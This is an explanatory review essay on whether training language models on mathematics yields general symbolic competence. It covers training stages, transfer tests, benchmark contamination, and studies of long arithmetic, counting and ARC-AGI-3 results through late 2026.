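# Does training on mathematics give language models general symbolic competence?

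## What is mathematical training, and what would count as general symbolic competence?

A large language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until those probabilities fit a very large body of writing. They then adjust it further so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Developers include mathematics at several points in this process, partly because people want models that can do mathematics, and partly in the hope that practice on mathematical problems will make a model reason better about everything else. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this hope "math for AI" in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*

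"Reasoning" is a broad term, so this section starts with symbolic tasks, which a solver can complete by applying explicit rules to symbols, whatever the symbols mean. Examples include adding two numbers, counting the r's in a word and evaluating a bracketed expression. Mathematics contains many such tasks, so they are a sensible place to look for any general skill that mathematical training gives a model.

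### One school problem, stage by stage

A library has 347 novels and 285 atlases, which makes 632 books. Adding the two numbers on paper takes two carries.

In pre-training, the model works through trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, write the objective as

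$$\max_\theta \sum_{x} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where x is a text in the training data, x_t is its t-th token, x_{<t} is everything before that token, and π_θ is the model with parameters θ. The library problem might turn up on a homework-help page. Training then pushes up the probability of "632" after "347 + 285 =". It does just the same for the page's chatty introduction, and for any wrong answer that a pupil posted underneath. Nothing marks the sum as a problem that needs solving. What comes out of this stage is a base model, which continues text but has had no training yet to follow instructions or solve set tasks.

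Most developers do not publish what goes into pre-training, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 5.93 trillion pre-training tokens, of which 152 billion, or 2.56%, come from a collection of mathematical web pages. The next stage, called midtraining, uses 100 billion tokens, and about 19% of that text is synthetic mathematics, meaning problems, solutions and explanations that other language models wrote or rewrote. During midtraining, the smaller Olmo 3 model's average on a set of mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8. The midtraining mix also contained code, question-and-answer pairs and worked reasoning, so the gain cannot be attributed to the mathematical text alone.

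Continual pre-training resumes the same next-token training on an existing model, using a large body of text from one field. DeepSeekMath-Base, which comes up often in this research, started as a model for programming code, and its developers then trained it further on a mathematical corpus. The library problem is handled the same way as before, except that far more of the surrounding pages are also mathematics.

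Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on pairs, each made up of a question and an answer to reproduce. The objective is the same as before, except that only the answer's tokens count. A short worked solution might read "347 + 285 = 632, so there are 632 books." A long one would add column by column, check that another method (350 + 285 = 635, then subtract 3) gives the same result, and only then answer. Researchers call this intermediate working a chain of thought, and describe it as long when it includes checking, backtracking and fresh attempts. Often a stronger model wrote it. Datasets of short solutions can contain hundreds of thousands of examples, whereas LIMO, one of the long-solution models that Zhou and colleagues examined, learned from 817. In both cases the model is trained to reproduce a particular wording, so it gets no credit if it would have reached 632 by another correct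 route.

Reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable answers drops the model solution altogether. The procedure in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is a good example. The prompt tells the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, and the model makes 16 attempts at each question. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward for a match, plus an equally weighted reward for keeping to the format. Each attempt then gets an "advantage", its reward relative to the group:

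$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts arrive at 632, leaving aside the format reward. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. An attempt that reaches 632 through bad reasoning still gets the full reward, because the reward doesn't depend on the working. Once all 16 attempts are correct, every advantage is zero. This stage therefore needs hard problems, because a capable model would almost immediately stop learning from a school sum.

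### Transfer, and the benchmarks that measure it

Transfer is the change in a model's performance on tasks outside the training domain, compared with the same model without that training. If a model solves 40% of a set of logic puzzles before training on mathematics and 46% after, transfer to those puzzles is six percentage points. Transfer is negative if performance falls. Tasks of the same kind as the training data are in-domain and the rest are out-of-domain, though deciding which tasks are of the same kind is often a matter of judgement.

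A handful of benchmarks recur throughout this research:

- GSM8K: school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. The library problem would be among the easiest.
- MATH: problems from school mathematics competitions.
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- GPQA: multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level.
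- LiveCodeBench: programming-contest problems, with new ones arriving over time so that testers can choose problems more recent than a model's training data.
- BIG-Bench Hard: 23 varied tasks on which earlier language models did worse than the average human rater.

Only BIG-Bench Hard contains symbolic tasks in the strict sense, such as closing brackets in the right order. It mixes them with other tasks, such as recommending films, so its average can rise without any symbolic gain. Some of these tests also leave little room for improvement. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, the strongest model that Ettinger and colleagues describe, scores 96.2% on MATH and 88.6% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 57.5% on GPQA.

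### A ladder of tests from one sum

A more direct way to test for symbolic competence is to start with a sum the model can do and change it step by step.

A first test is to change the numbers, say to 418 + 367. Success shows little more than that the model has not merely memorised "347 + 285 = 632". *Learning to Execute* (2014), an early study of neural networks that predict the output of small programs, pointed out that there are many ways to add fairly well without knowing how to add. A network could add each column and ignore the carries. This gives 522 for the library problem, but the right answer whenever no carry arises, as in about three in ten three-digit sums. Or it could memorise every two-digit sum and combine them.

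GSM Symbolic applies this test to word problems by treating school problems as templates and varying the details. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives scores on both GSM Symbolic and GSM8K for ten base models. All ten score between 16 and 31 points lower on the varied problems. Memorised GSM8K questions could produce that gap, though some of it could also come from the variants being harder.

The next test is a longer sum, such as 34,825,917 + 60,719,486. The rule for adding columns is the same however many columns there are, so a model that has the rule should be able to add numbers with more digits than any it met in training. Researchers call this length generalisation. Success on longer sums rules out many explanations that success on new numbers does not. Language-model baselines in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) often fitted the examples of a labelling task without recovering the rule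 that generated the labels, which suggested memorisation specific to one length. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a longer sum also gives a model that has the rule more chances to make a mistake.

The library sum can also be written with letters in place of digits. If k, v and z stand for 3, 4 and 7, and t, w and r for 2, 8 and 5, it becomes kvz + twr. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 in this way. Each prompt gave a dictionary of invented symbols for the digits and operators, followed by a sum. When the symbols were meaningless strings of letters, the models got 94% to 100% of the sums right. In another test, the symbols were chosen to spell out a question, so that 34825 + 6071 appeared as "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". GPT-4o and DeepSeek's r1 fell to 40%, while o1 still scored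 94%.

The dictionary lets a model translate the meaningless letters back into digits and add in the usual way. The high scores with those letters therefore show that the model can follow a substitution and then add, but not that its addition does not depend on which symbols are used. The lower scores show that the symbols' meanings interfered with a task in which meaning should play no part.

The last step is an operation that nobody has used before. Let a ⊕ b be the result of subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column, then reversing the order of the digits. For 347 ⊕ 285, the subtraction gives 142, so the answer is 241. A model that gets this right on many pairs of numbers, from the definition alone, can carry out a procedure it has only just read, which is close to what people mean by general symbolic competence.

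Learning a new rule from examples is a different ability from following its definition on request. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024) gives evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar operation from examples. Its models learned that an invented operator gives the same result in either order, and learned this as well as they did for "+". But 3,000 training examples were not enough, and test accuracy passed 99% only somewhere between 10,000 and 20,000 examples.

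### Three accounts of what training does

Suppose a model climbs some way up this ladder after mathematical training. There are at least three stories about why.

One possibility is that the model stores cases and local tricks. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) test this in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*. Removing similar examples from the training data should hurt a model that relies on them, but should hardly matter if the model has the rule. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on sums of two numbers between 0 and 99. It scored 100% on randomly chosen test sums. When they withheld a solid block of 441 sums around 50 + 50 and trained on everything else, over 95% of the data, accuracy dropped sharply inside the block.

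Tricks can be more sophisticated than looking up a neighbour. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) traced arithmetic in language models to a sparse set of neurons, each of which responds to a particular pattern of inputs, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between memorisation and a proper algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found what looks more like an orderly procedure in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where information about different parts of an addition, including carrying, becomes readable at different layers.

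The second explanation is that training teaches procedures that other tasks share, such as keeping track of a running state or splitting a problem into cases. The best evidence for something like this comes from within mathematics. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, fine-tuned five base models on small sets of worked solutions that shared either a topic or a solution method with the test problems. For a test on probability problems solved using an invariant (a quantity that stays fixed while other things change), a model might study counting problems solved by the same method, or probability problems solved by another one. Training on the same method produced higher scores than training on the same topic in all 20 comparisons, by 10.8 points on average, even though the same-topic problems were worded more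 like the test. For one model, Qwen3-4B, same-topic training left scores 6.3 points lower than before fine-tuning. Solutions that share a method may also share phrasing, so the result doesn't quite prove that the models learned a portable procedure. Counting is also much closer to probability than to logic puzzles, so this is a more limited kind of transfer.

The third explanation is elicitation, meaning that the model already had the ability and training brought it out. Base models often do badly for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability, such as rambling or putting the answer where the marking program can't extract it. Goudarzi and colleagues warn against reading low base scores as a lack of mathematical knowledge, since prompt format and answer extraction also affect the scores. If elicitation is the explanation, a few hundred examples could produce large gains on many tasks at once,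 but not on tasks the base model could never do in any number of attempts.

| After mathematical training | Cases and local tricks | Shared procedures | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | Gains near the training examples, holes elsewhere | Gains throughout | Gains if the base model was underperforming |
| Longer sum | Little or no gain | Gains, with more slips as length grows | Gains up to lengths the base model sometimes managed |
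| Letters for digits | No gain, unless the model can translate back | Gains | Gains if the base model could already follow a substitution |
| Invented operation | No gain | Gains where the new rule reuses practised steps | Gains if the base model could already follow a stated rule |

The accounts can all be true of the same model, for different tasks. The shared-procedures and elicitation accounts predict nearly the same scores after training, so telling them apart requires examining the model closely before mathematical training.

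### What a fair test needs

The choice of baseline therefore matters. Comparing a mathematics model with an unrelated general model reveals very little, because the two also differ in size, data and other ways. Zhou and colleagues compare each model with a counterpart that lacks the mathematical training. For DeepSeekMath-Base, the counterpart is the code model it was built from. Both receive the same general conversation training before the test, since otherwise the effects of that training could be mistaken for effects of the mathematics.

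Even then, one confound remains, because the mathematics model has had more training. Ettinger and colleagues control for this in some of their trial runs by matching the number of tokens. They compare training on 5 billion tokens of the candidate data plus 5 billion of ordinary web text with training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone.

Scores also need to be compared with what guessing would achieve, which is close to zero on AIME and 25% on GPQA, where each question has four options. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the code model scored 23.2% on GPQA, and the model produced by training it further on mathematics scored 25.3%. Neither did noticeably better than chance, so the two-point difference is weak evidence of a gain. Ettinger and colleagues dropped some yes-or-no tests because models under development tended to swing between always giving the more common answer and always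 giving the less common one.

Finally, the test items must be absent from the training data, which is hard to ensure. When Ettinger and colleagues searched their midtraining sources for strings of words that also appeared in benchmarks, they found complete test sets, often inside well-known public datasets. Removing the overlap lowered scores substantially on some benchmarks. But on GSM8K, which had leaked in full, the model did better without the leaked copies, apparently because their format differed from the test's.

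String matching also misses training problems that resemble a benchmark's without copying them. One of the Olmo 3 sources consists of 100 new problems modelled on each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. Even if none of them copies a test question, a high score on MATH afterwards is an in-domain result and isn't evidence of transfer. Logic puzzles may not test transfer either. They are out-of-domain for a set of mathematics problems, but the base model may already have been trained on plenty of them, and the Olmo 3 midtraining mix does include worked reasoning about puzzles. Anyone can look this up for Olmo 3, but for most models only the developer can.

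## Are mathematics models better than general models at plain symbolic tasks?

In 2024, mathematics models were at best slightly better than general models at plain symbolic tasks, and only on small inputs. The evidence comes mainly from *Investigating Symbolic Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Dave, Kifer and colleagues, 2024), which tested three mathematics models and five general ones on sums, products and counting exercises that weren't framed as word problems. Those models are now old, and the comparison was loose. Newer tests cover much stronger models but mostly leave out mathematics models.

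### Eight models, five tasks

Four of the models were commercial: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The other four had openly available parameters. Meta's Llama 2 13B is a general model with 13 billion parameters, and the mathematics models Llemma, DeepSeek and MetaMath had 7 billion each. None of the eight could use a calculator or run code. The prompts described the task, gave no worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step", a phrase that gets many models to write out their working.

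- Sums: add up between 5 and 500 two-digit numbers.
- Modulo-10 expressions: evaluate a bracketed expression in single digits and give the remainder after dividing by 10. For example, ((7 + 5) × 3) − 8 is 28, so the answer is 8. Lengths ran from 5 to 2,000.
- Decimals: evaluate an expression whose numbers have one to six digits after the point.
- Multiplication: multiply two whole numbers with between 2 and 12 digits in total.
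- Counting: say how often a given letter occurs in a random string of 5 to 2,000 characters.

With 100 items at every size, that makes 3,700 questions per model.

Dave and colleagues sorted the tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks formal languages by the kind of memory a simple machine needs to process them. A machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory can tell whether a string contains an even number of a's. To match brackets nested to any depth, it also needs a stack, a pile of notes where it can reach only the top one. To multiply numbers of any length, it needs a tape that it can move along in both directions and overwrite. In this classification, the sums and the modulo-10 expressions need a stack, multiplication and decimals need a tape, and counting needs only a counter. A task's rank does little to predict which models did well on it. GPT-4 had the best results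 on both tape tasks and on the modulo-10 expressions, but it trailed other models on sums and counting, which need no more memory than those tasks.

Every model got worse as the inputs grew. The commercial models declined later than the open ones, and Gemini declined last on the sums. Llama 2 13B beat the mathematics models as a group only at counting, so mathematical training appears to have helped on four of the five tasks, even against a general model nearly twice the size. Of the three mathematics models, DeepSeek did best overall, but Llemma did not benefit and came last of all eight models on every task.

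In the sample replies that Dave and colleagues print, the models evidently responded to "step by step" in different ways. Asked for the total of 20 numbers, Gemini wrote out the entire sum as its only step and answered 895 instead of 975. Claude 3 Haiku correctly multiplied 4 by 898 to get 3,592, but its written working didn't produce that answer: it multiplied 4 by 8, by 9 and by 0, then added the results to make 68. GPT-4 worked through a decimal expression properly until it got the last product wrong. Some of the decline with length may come from models that wrote no useful working.

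The models' 4,096-token limit also made the largest inputs nearly impossible. Keeping a running total over 500 numbers takes perhaps ten tokens a step, or 5,000 altogether, and a string of 2,000 characters leaves about two tokens per character. But accuracy started to fall at much smaller sizes, so the limit can't explain the whole decline.

Qian, Wang and colleagues had already reported similar failures on even simpler tasks in *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022). GPT-3 copied random numbers of up to 80 digits almost perfectly, but it couldn't reliably copy more than about 30 digits when they were all the same. It also did poorly at reversing lists of more than 20 words. T5, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned on numbers of up to five digits, copied only 78% of five-digit repeats such as 22222. Their explanation is that a model finds its place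 in a number by matching the last few digits it has written, which doesn't work when all the digits are the same.

Qian and colleagues succeeded when they had the model write cursor movements (move right, copy, check for the end) instead of digits, and let a small program add the single digits. With fifteen examples of up to five digits, the model reached 100% accuracy at every length they tried, up to 80 digits for copying and 30 for adding. A year later, in *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on multiplication, puzzles and dynamic programming, in which a solver builds an answer from stored answers to smaller problems. According to Dave and colleagues' summary, performance fell markedly as problems grew larger, and neither examples in the prompt nor fine-tuning prevented this.

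### Practice on the task itself

Dave and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the tasks they tested, rather than on mathematics in general. For addition, they trained it on sums of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers, with 300 examples of each length, then tested it on those lengths and on sums of 200 and 500 numbers. For counting, they used 300 strings at each of four lengths from 50 to 500 characters. On both tasks, the model improved on short inputs and became slightly worse on long ones, and the performance curves before and after training had much the same shape. They took this as a sign that models store cases instead of learning rules.

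Even direct practice did not extend to longer sums, so it seems less likely that web pages about calculus will improve a model's addition. But the practice included only 1,500 examples. The invented operator in *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* took more than 10,000 examples to learn, even without any change in length.

### How far the 2024 comparison can be trusted

Llama 2 13B is the only open general model in the study, and it's a poor comparison for the mathematics models because it has almost twice their parameters and none of them started from it. Isolating the effect of mathematics training on Llemma would require comparing it with the 7-billion-parameter model its developers started from, which Dave and colleagues didn't test. The four commercial models can't substitute for it, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their models' sizes.

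The study has one real before-and-after pair, Llemma and this version of MetaMath, which its developers made by fine-tuning Llemma on mathematics questions and answers. MetaMath did better, but Llemma is a base model, and the prompts in this test were instructions ("You are a multiplication engine"). Fine-tuning on questions and answers teaches a model to respond to questions, as well as whatever mathematics it teaches, and the improvement could come entirely from learning to respond. Llemma's last place may also reflect how it handles instructions more than how well it does arithmetic.

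DeepSeek, the best "mathematics model" in the study, may have been a general model. Dave and colleagues describe it as trained on mathematical datasets such as OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, but the paper they cite for it is about DeepSeek's general-purpose model.

The decline with size is well supported, because all eight models showed it on all five tasks. The ranking of mathematics models against general ones is too confounded by size, instruction training and labelling to support a conclusion either way.

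### Long arithmetic in 2025 and 2026

Since then general models have become far better at arithmetic, provided they write out their working. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models without written working. Each prompt asked for the sum of two numbers and added "Write just the answer." They set 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits, and the models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run code, which usually wrote a short program to do the sum. Most models were already making errors at 20 digits. Bie and colleagues point out that this is odd, given that language models from Google and OpenAI had won medals in international mathematics competitions, since people learn to add long before they can solve olympiad problems.

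*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports results for the same models at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much working a model does before it answers. GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right, to 15 significant digits, at minimal effort and 97.8% at maximal effort. Its accuracy rose from 6.6% to 91.4% on division and from 76.6% to 98.4% on addition. DeepSeek v3.1 rose from 20.2% to 63.6% on multiplication when its reasoning was switched on. GPT-5's training was the same at both settings, so when two models do different amounts of working, a difference in their scores may not be due to training.

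The best recent figures come from *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026), which tested ten language models on 31 October 2026. The 220 problems were sums of two numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits each and products of two numbers with 2 to 20 digits each, with 20 problems at every length. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens, and the description of the set-up mentions no tools. The table below shows how many problems each model answered correctly, out of 20 at each of the harder lengths and out of 220 overall.

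| Model | 20-digit products | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | All 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 | 199 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 168 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5 | 17 | 6 | 0 | 156 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 152 |
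| gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 149 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 121 |

The top three models got every product right. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers involves 40 digits in total, while the largest products in the 2024 test involved 12. Accuracy still falls with length, but for the best models it now starts to fall somewhere past 100 digits. Each model had one attempt per problem, so the difference between 217 and 216 is not meaningful.

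Many of the low scores occurred because models ran out of tokens before finishing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on 17 of the 20 longest sums, and Qwen3.5-27B did so in 93 of its 99 failures. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 instead made errors in answers that they finished well within the limit and that looked just like correct ones. A chain of thought doesn't always help. The smallest model in the test, Qwen3.5-0.8B, solved 23 problems without one and only 3 with one, because it kept writing until it hit the limit.

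All ten of these are general models, but Mohsenvand also trained the same Qwen3.5-0.8B as an arithmetic specialist for comparison. The design resembles the cursor movements of Qian and colleagues. The model receives three cells of a worksheet at a time, for instance two digits and a carry, and outputs the result for that column, while an ordinary program moves the view along. The procedures for adding, multiplying and dividing produce only 2,446 different views. The model handled 12 of them correctly before training and all of them afterward. Because it receives only one small view at a time, the length of the number does not matter. It solved all 220 problems.

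So an arithmetic specialist with under a billion parameters can match or beat the strongest general models at arithmetic if a conventional program keeps track of its place in the calculation. But the skill did not carry over to other tasks. An early version of the training lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 16.4 points. A later conversational version, which could use the worksheet whenever it needed a calculation, scored 5.8 points below the original model on GSM8K school problems that were not used in its development. Mohsenvand found the loss both where the model used the worksheet and where it didn't, which suggests that multi-step reasoning had suffered. The training was practice on single columns, which is much narrower than a mathematical education, but the result shows that a model can do arithmetic perfectly without reasoning well about word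 problems.

### Counting and keeping track

Counting has improved less clearly. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that leading models could reliably count one word in a paragraph but did considerably worse when counting several at once, and missed occurrences in long paragraphs. Small open models are much weaker. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families counted letters with accuracy close to the 33% expected from random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the word was.

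Reasoning before answering can help or hurt here too. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on counting in long texts, with its thinking mode on and off. In a run with an extension for handling long inputs, the model averaged higher with thinking on at every length. Without the extension, when it had to find a single item at the longest length, it was right 22 times out of 30 with thinking off and 14 times with thinking on. Twelve of the replies with thinking on reached the 4,096-token limit, and nine of those were repeating themselves.

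The same work on simple reasoning tasks included a logic exercise that resembles swapping letters for digits in a sum. The model has to pick which of four assignments of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. Models did best when the variables were single letters and worst when they were random strings of 20 characters, although the logic was identical. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* suggests that such problems probably use single letters in the training data, though long random strings are also harder to copy accurately.

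Results are similar on tests in which a model has to apply rules repeatedly. *CogniLoad* (2025) uses puzzles that describe people and then change their attributes line by line. Apart from running out of space, the most common error was losing track of the current state. On the longest puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of space in 268 of 350 cases, compared with 32 for GPT-5. *SokoBench* (2026) used about the simplest planning problem there is, pushing a box down a corridor. Reasoning models still failed when the corridor was long enough, which the paper attributes mainly to difficulty with counting. *LongReasonArena* (2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that accuracy fell steadily as the number of required steps rose, though the reasoning models stayed well ahead of the others. None of these tests included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, so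 the results are weak evidence about the best models at the end of 2026.

### Reasoning models and unfamiliar games

By 2025, the more informative comparison was between models with and without reasoning training, meaning reinforcement learning on checkable answers. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers, in areas including algebra, arithmetic, graphs, logic and games. On the hard settings, with no examples in the prompt, the reasoning-trained models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini scored 63.5%, 59.5% and 55.1%. The models without reasoning training scored lower, with Llama 4 Maverick at 41.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 40.3% and Gemma 3 27B at 20.3%.

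Stojanovski and colleagues conclude that this training develops broadly applicable skills. They may be right, but these scores can't establish it, because the models come from different companies and differ in size, age and data, and o3-mini was never compared with a version of itself without the reasoning training. The same paper's transfer experiments are better suited to the question because they compare a model with itself. The reasoning models also scored lower on harder settings. Between the easy and hard settings, o3-mini lost 71.9 points on the code tasks and 25.6 on the algorithmic ones.

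ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a model can handle rules it has never seen. It consists of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so a player has to find out what each action does and what the goal is, and then plan. This makes it harder than problems with an invented operation such as ⊕, where the definition is given.

By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about networks, yet it scored low on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Its low scores were due in good part to a lack of memory, not ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes to how the test ran the model. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning from turn to turn, and the other condensed old material when the record grew too long. With both enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol finished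 all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

Scores have since risen a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% on an adapted one that preserves its reasoning. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play, which is a highly symbolic method. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures cited in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The model is the same in both cases, so the gap of about 30 points comes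 from the set-up.

### Whether specialists still lead anywhere

General models leave mathematics specialists little room to do better. A specialist can't improve on a general model's 20 out of 20 on 20-digit products. GPT-6 Astra, a general model also sold as an assistant that fills in tax forms, scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

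Systems built for one particular test still top some leaderboards. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track of the 2026 ARC Prize competition with 72.56%. The winning entries had to be able to run offline. Like the worksheet model, these systems specialize in the task itself, so their success is not evidence that broad training in mathematics makes a model better at such tasks.

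One would expect specialist mathematics models to keep an advantage over general models longest in formal proof. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, whose checker accepts or rejects every step, so developers can train a model on a large number of attempts without a human marker. Ordinary text contains little Lean, which ought to handicap a general model. Even so, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a Lean proof that came by way of Anthropic's general model Claude, though Mowshowitz had not yet examined the proof. One proof, even of a major theorem, doesn't show which kind of model is better at formal proof in general. A specialist might still be cheaper or more reliable on the thousands of routine lemmas that make up most formal work, and only a trial on the same theorems with the same budget would settle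 that.

The general models have probably absorbed a lot of mathematics themselves, but their scores don't show whether that is why they won. OpenAI credits Astra to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and doesn't say how much of any of them was mathematics. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of pure language models, was impressed by Astra's symbolic methods but complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that outsiders know little about how the system works. Even publishing the data may not settle the question, as was the case with Olmo 3's mixed midtraining data.

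Training on code alone, or reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, could plausibly teach a model to track state and follow exact rules. A developer who knows that models fail at long addition can also generate a few million examples to train on. To show that the mathematical data made the difference, someone would have to train a second Astra with the same recipe, replacing that data with an equal amount of something else. OpenAI has published no such model, and training one at that scale would be extremely expensive.

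## Does a model that fails on longer inputs lack the rule?

All eight models in the 2024 comparison got worse as the inputs grew, and Dave and colleagues concluded that the models had stored answers instead of learning to compute them. In their account, a model stores "knowledge tuples", each containing a problem and its answer, such as (347, 285, 632). A model could instead use a small set of rules to work through any problem of the same kind. The researchers argue that tuples would require many parameters and rules very few, and that the models' failures resemble those of a system that stores tuples.

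### The cost of storing every product

Take the multiplication of two four-digit numbers. With leading zeros allowed, each number has 10,000 possible values, so there are 10^8 pairs. A tuple holds eight digits for the two numbers and up to eight more for the product. A decimal digit takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so a tuple takes about 53 bits and the whole table takes

$$10^8 \times 16 \times \log_2 10 \approx 5.3 \times 10^9 \text{ bits}$$

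Dave and colleagues assume, from earlier research on memorisation, that a language model can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the table would need about 2.7 billion parameters (they report 2 billion). They report that the machine would need 28 parameters.

The estimate of 28 parameters is much too low. It counts 2.6 bits for which of six states the machine is in and 53 bits for the digits on its tape, at two bits per parameter. That covers the machine's memory at one moment in one problem, but leaves out the rules, which a model would have to learn. The rules specify what to write and where to move for every combination of state and symbol. Six states and eleven symbols (the digits and a blank) make 66 rules of about 7.6 bits each, which adds about 250 parameters. A real machine would need even more, because this one adds a whole multiple of a number to the output in a single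 move. Still, a machine a thousand times larger would be tiny compared with the table. Rules therefore take far less space to store than answers, but this is not evidence about whether training produces rules or stored answers.

The same arithmetic gives the largest problems that a model of a given size could store. For 7 billion parameters, the limits are products of two numbers with 8 digits between them, sums of 363 two-digit numbers, and letter counts in strings of 100 million characters. The counting limit doesn't explain the failures, since accuracy fell on strings of at most 2,000 characters. Dave and colleagues reply that models use most of their capacity for language. They also cite the better performance of larger models as evidence of storage, but a larger model might equally apply a rule more reliably.

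GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, three of the strongest models of late 2026, correctly multiplied all 20 pairs of 20-digit numbers that Mohsenvand gave them. There are about 10^40 such pairs, too many for a model to store every product, so the models must have built these products from smaller pieces.

### One slip in a hundred

Suppose that a model does have the rule for addition. It works down a list keeping a running total, gets 1% of the additions wrong, independently of one another, and never corrects a mistake. A list of N numbers takes N − 1 additions, so

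$$P(\text{correct total}) = 0.99^{N-1}$$

A model assumed to have the rule but apply it unreliably would then be correct on 96% of lists of 5 numbers, 83% of lists of 20, 37% of lists of 100 and 0.7% of lists of 500. It would fail almost every time on the longest lists in the 2024 test. Falling accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a model has stored cases or is applying a rule unreliably.

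*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. The model in the example above has an even chance of getting through 69 additions. If it made one slip in a thousand, it would have an even chance of getting through 693, and a tester might well think it had only now learned to add. The paper also reports that accuracy per step changes over long tasks and that models may correct their own mistakes, so it is a simplification to assume independent slips at a constant rate.

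The simplification still fits some results. If Claude Opus 5.5 slipped on one column in 6,000, it would get 98% of 100-digit sums, 95% of 300-digit sums and 85% of 1,000-digit sums right. In Mohsenvand's test, it got 20, 19 and 17 out of 20 right at those lengths. With so few problems at each length, many other curves would fit too.

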